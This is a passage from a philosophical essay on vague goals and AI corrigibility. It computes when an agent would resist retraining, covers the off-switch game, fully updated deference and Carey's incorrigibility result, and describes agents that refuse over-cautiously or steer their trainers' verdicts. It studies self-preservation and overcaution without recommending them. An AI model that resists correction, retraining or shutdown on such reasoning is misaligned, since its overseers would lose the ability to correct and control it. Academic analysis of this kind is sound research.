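If resisting is as bad as one misjudged case per 100, the agent accepts any cut-off from about 45.5 to 54.5. If resisting is as bad as five, the agent accepts any cut-off in the borderline range. It would accept 80 only if resisting were as bad as at least 25. The loss from a small change grows with the square of its size, so doubling the change quadruples the loss.

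This tolerance may not last if the agent expects a long future. Suppose resisting is as bad as misjudging 50 cases, however many cases follow. If a successor at 52 meets 10,000 harms, it will misjudge about 20 more of them than the agent would, so the agent accepts the change. If the successor meets a million harms, it will misjudge about 2,000 more, so the agent resists. A system that runs in very many copies could therefore have reason to resist even small changes, if it judges them by their total effect. This reason would not apply to a change that leaves its conduct the same.

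### When one mistake is much worse than the other

So far both kinds of mistake have counted equally, but many goals that developers would want to give an agent are prohibitions. Suppose an agent carries out tasks for people, each task causes some harm as a side effect, and the agent's goal forbids it to cause serious harm. By the standard of that goal, causing a serious harm is a loss of 20, and refusing a task whose harm wouldn't have been serious is a loss of 1. The agent has to choose a level of harm above which it refuses.

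If the agent has credence $p$ that a task's harm is serious, going ahead has an expected loss of $20p$ and refusing has an expected loss of $1-p$. The agent should refuse when $p$ is above $1/21$ (a little under 5 per cent), which happens at a grade of about 41. It should therefore refuse to cause a harm of grade 45, even though its credence that such a harm is serious is only 0.25.

With harms again spread evenly over the scale, the expected cost per 100 tasks of a cut-off between 40 and 60 is

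$$C(t) = \frac{20(t-40)^2 + (60-t)^2}{40}.$$

| Cut-off for refusing | Expected cost of serious harms caused | Expected cost of needless refusals | Total per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 40 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 41 | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.5 | 52.5 |
| 60 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Loosening the cut-off from 41 to 50 raises the agent's expected loss from about 9.5 to 52.5. Tightening it to 40 raises the loss only to 10, and tightening it by nine grades, to 32, raises it to 18. The increase from a nine-grade shift is therefore about five times as large when the cut-off is loosened as when it is tightened. If the loss from resisting is 10, the agent will accept any cut-off from about 30.5 to 45.3, so developers can tighten it by ten grades but loosen it by only a little over four.

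This resistance can work against the agent's own goal, even though an agent that insists on caution seems safer than one that insists on permission. The boundary is in fact at 53, so an agent refusing from 41 needlessly turns down 12 tasks in every 100. If developers noticed that it was too cautious and tried to move its threshold to 50, they would serve its goal by preventing nine of those refusals without causing a breach. Yet the agent has strong reason to resist this change, unless it can learn something from the fact that its developers want it.

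The asymmetry does not always favour restraint. Suppose an agent's goal is to prevent serious harm, and missing one is 20 times as bad as intervening needlessly. By the same arithmetic, it will intervene from 41 up, including in many matters that don't concern it, and will most strongly resist attempts to make it interfere less. Whether the agent tends to do too little or too much depends on which mistake is worse under its goal.

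A modification can also change how much mistakes matter to the agent without moving the boundary. If retraining cut the weight given to a breach from 20 to 5, the successor would start refusing at about 43.3, and the original agent would count this as a loss of about 3 per 100 tasks. "Serious" would still apply to the same harms, but the successor would want something different because it would trade breaches against refusals at a different rate.

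An absolute prohibition makes the problem worse. As the badness of a breach grows without limit, the best cut-off falls towards 40, where the agent's credence that a harm is serious reaches zero. It stops there only because the borderline range in this example has sharp ends. If the agent's credence fades gradually instead, the cut-off has no natural stopping point and the agent ends up refusing almost everything. Williams describes a related principle, that if it's wrong to bring something about, it's also wrong to risk it. Extended to vagueness, the principle would forbid any harm that isn't definitely not serious. That restores a stopping point, but "definitely" is vague as well, so the difficulty returns.

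Even with a penalty of 20, the agent's choices depend heavily on the lower end of the range. If the boundary might lie anywhere from 35 to 60, the best cut-off drops from 41 to about 36. For an agent that counts both mistakes equally, the same change lowers it only from 50 to 47.5. An agent with a strict prohibition therefore bases its choices largely on outlying possible meanings of "serious", which are the hardest to assign credences to.

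### Without a single credence

All these calculations use a single credence for each possible boundary, but Williams notes that even ordinary uncertainty might not take this form. Some philosophers think a person should suspend judgement about a borderline case. Others represent uncertainty with a set of credences, all of which the person is open to.

Suppose that the agent is open to every even spread 20 grades wide whose midpoint lies between 47 and 53. Staying at 50 is better than moving to 52 if the midpoint is below 51, and moving is better if it is above 51, so the agent has no settled preference between the two. It might pay a little to move to 52 and later pay a little to move back, ending where it began but without the money it paid. Williams makes the same point about someone who settles an indeterminate question first one way and then the other. He also notes that the problem disappears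 if the person applies standard decision rules to the whole sequence of choices, because paying to return to the starting point is definitely worse than staying there. An agent that plans ahead can therefore avoid this loss without settling on a single credence, but each modification it accepts limits what it can sensibly accept later.

Williams borrows an objection from the philosopher Ruth Chang that applies to goals with several parts. Suppose you can give a bag of goods to a charity for the arts or one for homeless people. You may think either choice is permissible. If the reason were that the two gifts had exactly equal expected value, adding a penny to the arts gift would oblige you to choose the arts, and it plainly doesn't. So ordinary uncertainty seems to be the wrong model for how such different values combine.

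The objection is weaker for an agent that wants only to prevent serious harm. Cut-offs of 45 and 55 tie exactly in its expected-loss calculation, and it doesn't seem odd for a small bonus to break the tie. But if the agent has to balance preventing injuries against leaving people free to take risks, and retraining would change that balance, we might doubt that there is a correct balance for it to be uncertain about. So the calculation is easier to defend when the vagueness is about how bad a harm is than when it is about how much the harm matters compared with something else.

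The calculation also works without a hidden boundary. Williams imagines a bower bird that values blue things, and considers a theory on which truth comes in degrees, so that something blue to degree 0.6 adds 0.6 to the value of the bird's surroundings. If a harm's degree of seriousness rises evenly from 0 at grade 40 to 1 at grade 60, then ignoring a harm of grade 55 is a mistake of size 0.75, and preventing it is a mistake of size 0.25. Adding up these mistakes across all grades gives the same losses as before, 5 for a cut-off of 50 and 30 for a cut-off of 80, although on this theory there is no unknown fact about where serious harm begins.

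Some rivals of epistemicism give a different answer. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, and the goal covers only harms that it is true to call serious, the agent should start acting at 60, and a successor that starts at 50 would be a change for the worse. Williams proposes that, for a supervaluationist, an agent facing an indeterminate question has to make up its mind and then stick to its answer in later cases. An agent that had settled on 50 in this way would judge that a successor at 52 misjudges two cases in every 100. The epistemicist agent expects only 0.2 extra mistakes per 100 cases, because it allows that 52 might be closer to the truth. Making up its mind would therefore give the agent more reason to resist small changes, even though it would know that it could easily have settled on 52 instead.

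### Does the agent have to care about the loss?

All of this assumes that the agent counts its successor's mistakes as a loss. Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires it to. They distinguish means-rationality, which is choosing suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality much as they describe means-rationality. The argument that agents will preserve their goals relies on means-rationality alone, so that it can apply to agents whose final goals we know nothing about. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that the aim is to predict some of an agent's instrumental goals by assuming only that it is minimally rational in this sense.

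Suppose the agent accepts the cut-off of 80 and later ignores a harm of grade 70. Its old goal definitely covered that harm, but its new goal doesn't. Southan and his colleagues would see no mistake in this, just as they see none when Marian lets herself lose the goal of painting a wall blue.

The natural reply, which they call the delay objection, is that the mistake happens when the agent accepts the modification. They answer that it is normally irrational to ensure now that you will lack the means you need later. Marian would be irrational, for example, if she threw away her paint while she still wanted the wall blue. But they hold that the rule has an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, since nobody can still have a goal and fail to achieve it because they abandoned it. The critic on LessWrong replies that people are irrational when they fail to take a necessary means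 to a goal, not when they fail to achieve it, so it doesn't matter that Marian has lost the goal by the second day.

Southan and a commenter disagree about a case in which Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. The commenter counts one failure if she abandons the goal and none if she keeps it, and concludes that she should keep it. Southan counts none either way, because by Tuesday the only goal she fails by declining is one she no longer has. He adds that cake isn't the best example.

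Another commenter puts the difference in symbols. Let $V_t$ be the agent's values at time $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the world then. An agent might try to maximise

$$\sum_t V_{0}(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t).$$

An agent that uses the sum on the left scores the whole future by its present values, so it counts every serious harm its successor ignores. An agent that uses the sum on the right scores each moment by the values it has at that moment. It would welcome a cut-off of 100, because almost nothing would then count as a failure. Southan says his argument doesn't assume an agent of this second kind. He claims only that abandoning a goal doesn't dissatisfy anything, and he allows that it may not satisfy anything either.

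The remaining case is an agent for which the old goal stops counting once it is gone. Such an agent would see no loss in a successor at 80, so it would give way if resisting had any downside. Southan doesn't predict that agents will behave this way, because his argument concerns only what rationality permits.

The critics' case seems stronger for a goal like preventing serious harm. The number of people who suffer harms of grade 70 doesn't fall when the agent stops caring about them, so an agent that wants to prevent those harms has a reason now to avoid becoming one that will allow them. Southan's argument better fits an agent that only wants to succeed at whatever goal it has at the time. One commenter doubts that an agent has a goal at all if it doesn't care whether the goal is accomplished, just as we would doubt someone who claimed to have the goal of finishing a report but had no desire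 to finish it. Southan defines a final goal more broadly, as anything pursued for its own sake, and points out that a superintelligent machine may not care about things in the way people do.

An agent may have other reasons to keep a goal. If it believes causing serious harm is morally wrong, it might have a moral reason not to become an agent that does so, and a being with well-being might be worse off after changing. Southan allows for both reasons but notes that they can't support a thesis about every rational agent, since some agents may have no moral beliefs or well-being. He also finds it plausible, as another commenter suggests, that the AI systems people actually build will protect their values, because humans do and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. This gives developers a reason to expect resistance, but it is based on how systems are likely to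 turn out rather than on rationality alone.

Critics of the wider argument can also accept a weaker claim. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow doubts much of what people say about convergent goals but still finds that rational agents have some bias towards preserving their desires. The calculations above need only this bias, provided that it makes the agent count at least part of its successor's errors as a loss. If the agent counted only a tenth of them, it would treat a successor at 80 as a loss of 2.5 cases per 100 instead of 25, and it would give way much sooner.

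Defenders of goal preservation accept that some goal changes are harmless. One of them describes a machine that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and plans to obtain materials first and make the paperclips afterwards. If killing people couldn't yield any more paperclips, the machine could drop "without killing anyone" from its goal and act exactly as before. Sharpening "serious" to 50 is a similar change as long as the agent's evidence and costs stay the same, so neither side would find it irrational to accept, but they disagree about the successor at 80.

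## Whether ignorance of its values makes an agent defer

So far the agent has judged each proposed cut-off by its own credences, without asking why its developers proposed it. But the developers may know something about its goal that it doesn't, and if so, their wish to change it is evidence about that goal. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed, as a safety measure, leaving a machine unsure of its objective so that it has a reason to accept correction from people who know the objective better.

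### The off-switch game

The proposal grew out of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues published in 2016. Inverse reinforcement learning uses someone's actions to infer what reward they seem to be pursuing. In the cooperative version, a human and a robot both aim to satisfy the human's preferences, but only the human knows them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles behind such a robot: its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

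Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when such a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action that has value $U$ for the human, and it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off. A rational human allows the action if $U$ is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth $U$ or 0, whichever is greater. On average,

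$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0),$$

and waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that $U$ might be positive and might be negative.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is already 90 per cent sure that she wants the hotel, but asking still has a slightly higher expected value than booking at once, 40.5 compared with 40.

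These gains depend on the link between Alice's answer and what the hotel is worth to her. If the off switch were pressed at random, waiting would be worth only some fraction of $U$, so it could never be better than both acting and shutting down.

### The value of free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose an agent must choose from a fixed set of options, and can first make a free observation. Let $f^*$ be the option that looks best beforehand. Whatever the agent observes, $f^*$ is still available, so the option that looks best afterwards is at least as good:

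$$\max_f \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[f^* \mid E].$$

If we average both sides over the possible observations $E$, weighting each by its probability, the left side becomes the value of choosing after the observation, and the right side becomes $\mathbb{E}[f^*]$, the value of choosing now. Free information therefore never lowers expected value for an agent that is sure to update its credences correctly and then pick the best option. It raises expected value if some possible observation would change the agent's choice.

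In the severity example, the agent's boundary is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60, and both kinds of mistake count equally.

| What the agent does | Expected misjudged cases per 100 |
|---|---|
| Stays at 50 | 5 |
| Learns which half of the range contains the boundary, and moves to 45 or 55 | 2.5 |
| Follows trainers who know the boundary | 0 |
| Follows a guess unconnected with the boundary | About 6.7 |

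The last figure assumes that the guess is also spread evenly from 40 to 60. Two points chosen independently in a range are on average a third of its length apart. The figure is consistent with Good's theorem, because an agent that has to follow the guess can no longer choose to stay at 50. Neth makes this point about the off-switch game, where deferring to Alice gives Rob information but also takes away an option, since he can't go ahead and book if she refuses.

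Suppose there is a one in four chance that the trainers know the boundary, and that otherwise they are guessing. The agent then gets 5 cases per 100 wrong on average, whether it follows them or ignores them. It does better if it hears their answer and then decides for itself. It adopts any cut-off they name between about 46.7 and 53.3, and uses the nearer of those limits if they name something more extreme, which reduces the errors to about 4.6 per 100. So the theorem supports listening to the trainers, but not leaving the decision to them.

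### The sealed envelope

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that doesn't know what its goal requires. A 2020 blog summary of the book's twelfth chapter gives the AI's final goal as "Maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope." The AI can't read the letter in the envelope, but it can form hypotheses about its contents and assign them probabilities.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the Berkeley proposal, uses the same picture. An AI guesses that the letter asks for paperclips and starts making them. It stops when its owner says the letter asks for something else, because it believes the owner has read the letter.

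Suppose instead that the developers haven't read the letter. The AI thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the letter asks for paperclips and a 30 per cent chance that it asks for staples, and the developers want to rewrite the AI so that it simply wants staples. If the AI accepts, its chance of doing what the letter asks falls from 70 to 30 per cent, and its successor won't change course even if someone later opens the envelope. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, just like a machine that knows what it wants. The AI knows that it wants whatever the letter describes, and the goal-preservation argument applies to that goal.

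An AI that doesn't know its values welcomes information about them but resists attempts to replace them. The robot in Berkeley's off-switch result accepts correction because it wants to satisfy human preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats this reliance on the robot's goal as a limitation, since getting a machine to optimise a human's utility function is a difficult open problem.

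### Ignorance that no evidence removes

If epistemicism is right, no one can read the number in the agent's letter, unless a more capable mind could. The agent's trainers learned the word "serious" from the same community and are no better placed to find the boundary. Their advice about a harm of grade 52 then gives the agent no information about whether the harm is serious. If they recommend 50, their best guess, following them neither helps nor hurts. If each trainer picks a number at random from the range, following one of them raises the expected loss to about 6.7.

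Ignorance of this kind makes no difference to how an agent behaves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that a machine that can't learn any more about its reward function acts exactly as if it knew its reward function to be the average of those it considers possible. For the severity agent, that average gives a harm of grade 45 a quarter of the weight of a definitely serious harm, and a harm of grade 55 three quarters. The agent knows these weights, so it can defend them against modification as it would any other goal. It will still tolerate small changes near the middle of the range, but only because it loses little from them.

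The hidden boundary also fails to give the agent the kind of doubt the off-switch argument needs. The agent is unsure only about borderline harms, which its trainers can't settle either. Both the agent and its trainers know the answer for a harm of grade 30 or 70.

Unlike the agent in the example, a real agent would not read every grade perfectly. It might misjudge how badly someone is hurt when a nurse in the room can see it, or have a fault from training that its developers have found and it hasn't. It has good reason to defer on such matters. The Berkeley proposal depends on this ordinary kind of ignorance, which vagueness doesn't increase.

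### Fully updated deference

Even ordinary ignorance may not make an agent defer for long, according to an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute known as the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains it with an AI that thinks humans are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch, and the AI concludes that humans don't want blue paperclips. It could then guess between the other two and be right half the time, or let the humans switch it off and pursue what they want themselves. Being switched off is better if the humans' efforts would achieve more than half of what the AI is aiming for.

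Yudkowsky argues that the AI can do better by refusing to be switched off, finding out which of the two the humans want, and producing it. If the humans want something quite different, the AI has only learned the details of the wrong goal, and nobody can correct it.

In an exchange the post reports, Russell replied that an AI could be this badly mistaken only if it initially gave the truth zero probability. He added that if it excluded the truth but allowed for something 0.1 per cent different, humans would probably still do far better than they could unaided. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when it expects that further evidence won't be worth the effort of gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He said the machine can also foresee that moment and protect itself in advance.

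Vagueness does not seem to help Russell here, even though an agent with a hidden boundary never becomes certain of its goal. Both sides of the exchange accept that what matters is whether the agent can still learn. Russell says that an AI with no possibility of gaining further information could maximise the average of the utility functions it considers possible. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* also concedes that uncertainty about a utility function makes a difference only while there is something left to learn about it. Even at the start, the agent has no way to learn where its hidden boundary lies, so its uncertainty about the boundary gives it no reason to defer.

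However, refusing to defer because of vagueness alone is fairly harmless. An agent that has narrowed its range to between 45 and 58 expects to misjudge 3.25 cases per 100, and trainers who can't know the boundary can't reliably improve on that. The greater danger is that the agent's range might not contain the boundary its developers intended. If faulty training left it sure that serious harm begins somewhere between 70 and 90, it would act from 80. In every 100 cases, it would then ignore 27 that are serious by the developers' standard of 53. Its range would be as wide as before, but it would dismiss the developers' protests about a harm of grade 60 as mistaken.

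### When the agent or the human is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can make a machine ignore instructions. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the robot believes the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$. A robot with this error prefers the risky action whatever $\theta$ is, so nothing the human tells it about $\theta$ can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases, the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, and the human loses 50. This lowers her average result by 2.5, which is more than the other cases can make up, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

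A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot sees no reason to obey it. The robot is uncertain about $\theta$ but completely certain about the formula containing it, and the error is in the formula. Hard-coding obedience raises the human's expected result to 0.9, but a robot that can avoid the situations in which the command works will do so. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

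Neth's objections apply even to a machine built without errors. Good's theorem covers only agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, or has no single credence, may prefer not to learn. Certainty about correct updating is also hard to justify, because exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical machine can malfunction.

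His other objection is that the answer a machine gets may be misleading, because the machine may mishear it or because people sometimes lie or deceive themselves about what they want. In the version of the hotel example where Rob is 90 per cent sure, booking without asking becomes the better choice once the chance that Alice's answer is misleading reaches about 1.2 per cent.

The same arithmetic gives a simple rule for the severity agent. Let intervening be worth 1 if the harm is serious and −1 if it isn't, with doing nothing worth 0, and suppose the trainers answer wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$. If the agent's credence that the harm is serious is $p$, asking first is worth $p - \varepsilon$ and deciding alone is worth $2p - 1$ or 0, whichever is greater. Asking is better exactly when

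$$\varepsilon < \min(p,\,1-p),$$

that is, when the trainers are less likely to be wrong than the agent is on its own. At grade 52 the agent has a 0.4 chance of being wrong, and so do trainers who use their best guess. At grade 59 the agent's chance of error is 0.05, so trainers who slip up one time in ten aren't worth asking.

One might reply that if Rob has good evidence that Alice's answers are unreliable, he is right not to ask her. Neth accepts this if Rob's starting credences are reasonable. But the proposal was meant to spare us from having to specify our preferences correctly, and specifying the right starting credences about them is presumably just as hard. Neth adds that rare failures still matter, since one irreversible action without permission might be catastrophic.

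Later work has relaxed the original assumptions or relied less on the agent's ignorance. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the human and the machine private information, because a powerful AI may well know things that its overseer doesn't. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which a cooperative agent reliably shuts down, one of which is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Trainers who can't locate a boundary will sometimes break that condition over borderline harms. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes in the machine's objective whether its off switch still works. That is much easier to check than a boundary at 53, though it too might have borderline cases, such as a system that has stopped while a copy of it runs elsewhere.

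*The Veto Variable* argues that machines with almost any goal will treat human override as something to avoid. It accepts that the strongest reply is an agent with well-founded uncertainty about its values and a correct model of the people overseeing it. Epistemicism makes the uncertainty well founded, but it also implies that the overseers can't resolve it, and an agent with a correct model of them would know this.

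### Verdicts that fix the boundary

All of this assumes that trainers are judging where an existing boundary lies. But if training helps to set the boundary of an agent's value, a trainer who rates an intervention as needless may be helping to decide where it lies.

How much this matters depends on the agent's goal. If the goal uses the public meaning of "serious", a few trainers have almost no influence on the boundary and no special knowledge of it. If the goal is to prevent whatever its trainers count as serious, now or later, their verdicts determine what counts, even if nobody knows where the English word's boundary lies. The agent then has strong reason to follow them, because its expected loss falls from 5 to 0 wherever they have given a clear answer.

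However, an agent with a goal of this kind has a reason to influence the verdicts. If it could persuade its trainers that almost nothing is serious, it would have almost nothing to prevent and would rarely fail. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) describes an agent that updates its values as "selecting the values that it will come to possess". Armstrong suggests picturing it as a series of agents, each using new information to determine the values of the next. An agent that sees its training this way may care which information it receives.

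The case is harder when past training has already set the boundary of an agent's value and new verdicts would move it. Suppose its trainers declare that a harm of grade 50 isn't serious. If they are reporting what they know about the existing boundary, it must lie between 50 and 60, so the agent should move its cut-off to 55, which lowers its expected loss from 5 to 2.5. If their declaration instead changes the boundary, the agent has learned nothing about where the old one was. Moving the cut-off to 55 then raises the expected loss from 5 to 6.25 by the standard of its old goal, although the move may be perfect by the standard of the new one.

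The agent can't settle whether its trainers are reporting or deciding. Accepting the verdict saves 2.5 cases if they are reporting and loses 1.25 if they are deciding, so the agent should accept it if its credence that they are reporting is above one third. An epistemicist agent has little reason to be that confident about a borderline harm. If it accepts the verdict anyway, it must have a reason other than learning, such as the downsides of resisting or a wish for its trainers to be in charge.

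### Is value learning epistemicist?

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, treat disputes about AI safety as problems of vagueness and classify some influential work on value learning as epistemicist. They define epistemicism as the view that resolving vagueness requires ranking all items of value against each other, and that such a ranking is possible. Their main example is the philosopher William MacAskill's method for choosing between moral theories, which scores options by how "choiceworthy" they are. They also include proposals to train machines on people's answers to questions about what they want. On their account, such work assumes a "Platonic value function", an absolute ordering of values that is currently unknown but that a capable enough machine could learn.

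This view differs from Williamson's. A complete ranking doesn't remove vagueness, since the severity scale ranks every harm and "serious" is still vague. Epistemicism also doesn't imply a complete ranking. Williamson's view implies that "this injury is worse than that loss of freedom" is either true or false. But that claim, "the loss is worse" and "they are equally bad" might all be false, in which case the two are not ranked.

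The more important difference is whether the values can be learned. On Williamson's view, nobody in our position can discover the boundaries. Dobbe and colleagues describe an unknown ordering that machines could discover, which is closer to the technological epistemicism that Kerr and Scharp discuss, on which our ignorance may be temporary.

Value learning shares one assumption with epistemicism, that there is an exact fact about what someone wants which they can't write down. In the off-switch game, the human's choices reveal this fact, because she stops the robot exactly when its action would be bad for her. A hidden boundary has no such effect on anyone's choices. So epistemicism can give value learning the idea that there is something to learn, but not that the robot can learn it. Value learning may not even need there to be an exact fact, because the calculations work equally well if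 the distribution over possible utility functions describes a preference with no exact content.

The alternative that Dobbe and colleagues recommend comes from Ruth Chang. She holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. Someone facing such a choice can create a reason for one option by committing to it. If trainers' verdicts about difficult cases are commitments of this kind, an agent that follows them is accepting a decision rather than learning where a boundary was.

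Dobbe and colleagues' case study is a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition system. The American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress against a set of arrest photographs and got false matches, disproportionately of people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommends for high-risk tasks. Dobbe and colleagues want the people such a system affects to have a say in choices like that of the threshold, and a right to object. An epistemicist can agree, because even if there is an exact threshold at which the system becomes safe, nobody can find out what it is, so someone has to choose a number.

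## Whether an agent has reason to care where the boundary lies

The calculations so far have assumed that the agent cares which side of the boundary a harm falls on. A harm of grade 53 counts in full and a harm of grade 52.9 doesn't count at all, although the two injuries are almost the same. If it is unreasonable to care about that difference, the agent's only reason to mind a modification that moves the boundary is the effect on its conduct.

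### Caring once the exact facts are in

In *Vagueness and Thought* (2018), the philosopher Andrew Bacon defends a principle he calls Indifference, which holds that once all the exact facts are fixed, it is irrational to prefer that a vague description apply. Suppose a person has the same money, faces the same prices and gets the same treatment from others in two outcomes, but counts as rich in only one of them. According to Indifference, nobody can rationally prefer the outcome in which they count as rich.

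The principle still allows people to care about vague matters as means or signs. Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, illustrates this with a cancer test. Someone who takes the test cares about the result only because it indicates whether she has cancer. Once she knows that for certain, she will stop caring whether the test was positive, even if she never learns the result. On Bacon's view, all vague matters are like the test. You may care whether a fossil from your garden is very old, but it would be odd to go on caring after you had learned its exact age.

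Let $w$ be a complete description of an outcome in exact terms, including the grade of every harm, and let $S$ mean that the worst harm in it is serious. Indifference requires every rational utility function to satisfy

$$u(w \wedge S) = u(w \wedge \neg S).$$

The severity agent breaks this rule. It counts ignoring a harm of grade 54 as a failure if the boundary is at or below 54 and as the right decision if the boundary is higher, even though the harm is the same in both cases.

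Bacon allows an agent to care whether a harm has a grade of at least 53, because that is a precise matter. So an agent could rationally care whether a harm reaches 53 but not whether it is serious, even if the serious harms are exactly those graded 53 or higher. Spencer finds this contrast hard to believe. He thinks it is strange to care for its own sake whether a glass is at least 65.7 per cent full, and just as strange to care whether it is at least pretty full. He suspects that the two concerns are either both rational or both irrational.

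Like the epistemicist, Bacon accepts that every statement is either true or false, but he doesn't think that vagueness is merely ignorance. If it were, he says, there would be no reason to accept Indifference, because people care about many things they can't find out, such as whether a lost explorer died in pain. An epistemicist who treats the boundary as one more hidden fact would therefore need other grounds for being indifferent to it. According to Spencer, Bacon offers no master argument for Indifference and relies on the surrounding theory to support it. The principle's appeal comes from a common feeling that it doesn't matter exactly where in the borderline region the line falls.

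MacFarlane finds the principle counterintuitive because the things people most plainly want for their own sake, such as health, happiness, love and peace, are all vague. We usually suppose that people want exact things, such as a 5 per cent pay rise, as a means to the vague ones. Bacon accepts that his view reverses this, and says that happiness comes as a side effect of pursuing more specific things. MacFarlane replies that this may be good advice about how to become happy, but it doesn't follow that happiness isn't worth wanting for itself. He also doubts that a theory of vagueness should settle long-standing disputes about what is ultimately worth wanting.

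### A threshold for pain

Spencer considers a similar objection about pain. It seems obvious that we can rationally care whether there is pain, and "pain" is vague. He isn't convinced by it, although he rejects Indifference in the end.

He assumes that painfulness comes in exact degrees and that a sensation is a pain if its degree is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 12. Someone with de re concern cares whether a sensation is painful to a degree above 12 in particular, so their concern is sensitive only to how painful the sensation is. Someone with de dicto concern cares whether the sensation is above the threshold for pain, whatever that threshold is, so their concern is also sensitive to where the threshold lies.

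That second sensitivity causes the problem. Suppose you know that the worst sensation anyone is having is painful to degree $d$, and that this makes it a borderline pain. You would still prefer that it not be a pain. Since its painfulness is fixed, it can fail to be a pain only if the threshold is at or above $d$, so your preference is about where the threshold lies. The sensation feels the same wherever the threshold is. Spencer calls this preference bizarre. He concludes that it is sensible to care about pain, but not to care about it over and above how painful things are. He says much the same about friendship and beauty.

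The severity agent would be in this position if it knew that an unavoidable harm had grade 54 and hoped that the harm wasn't serious. It would be hoping that the boundary was above 54, which wouldn't help the injured person.

Williamson's epistemicism lets an agent care about a boundary without knowing where it lies, because it treats vagueness as a feature of words and the things people want as exact. Spencer notes that if everything we can want is exact, the claim that there is pain is the claim that something's painfulness exceeds one particular degree. By the same reasoning, if serious harm begins at 53, an agent that wants to prevent serious harm wants to prevent harms of 53 or more. Its concern is de re, although it doesn't know that 53 is the boundary.

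In *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, Hawthorne repeats an example of Williamson's in which the vague phrase "the greatest prime number much less than 100" and the exact phrase "the prime number between 72 and 78" might both stand for 73. If they do, a machine trying to print the greatest prime number much less than 100 is trying to print 73, and might not know it.

This protects the agent from wanting something bizarre about thresholds, but leaves it with an arbitrary goal. Nothing about an injury of grade 53 makes it a better place for the boundary than one of grade 52.9. If the agent could see its goal written out in numbers, it might wonder why it wanted the boundary there.

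### Vague things that seem worth wanting

Spencer rejects Indifference because some vague matters are unlike pain. One is whether food is tref, or forbidden by Jewish dietary law. It isn't bizarre for someone who keeps kosher to know exactly what was in a dish and how the cook prepared it, and still care whether it was tref. Someone who didn't care would be, at least to some degree, an outsider to the practice.

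Another example is moral permissibility. In a case from Schoenfield, Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and somewhere in between the cases are borderline. Spencer thinks that if Darryl looked away for 31 seconds and knew every exact fact about it, a decent parent in his place would still hope that he had acted permissibly, and we would worry about a father who didn't care. If someone worries whether a sensation is a pain, we can ask why it matters when they know exactly how painful it is, but the same kind of question doesn't have the same effect on Darryl.

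Dougherty (2013) draws a similar contrast in *Vague Value*. If you know the exact shade of a reddish-orange patch and know that the conventions for "red" don't settle whether it is red, there is nothing more you would want to know. But if you are deciding whether you may destroy a nineteen-week fetus, knowing its biology and the conventions for "permissible" doesn't settle what to do.

Moral comparisons provide a more formal argument. Let $x$ be an exactly described outcome in which someone has a short, intense pain, and $y$ one in which the same person has a long, milder pain. Suppose it is borderline which is better. Write $B_x$ for "$x$ is better" and $B_y$ for "$y$ is better". Someone who wants whichever is better will have

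$$u(x \wedge B_x) > u(y \wedge B_x) \quad\text{and}\quad u(y \wedge B_y) > u(x \wedge B_y).$$

Indifference requires that $u(x \wedge B_x) = u(x \wedge B_y)$ and $u(y \wedge B_x) = u(y \wedge B_y)$, because only the vague facts differ. Putting these together gives

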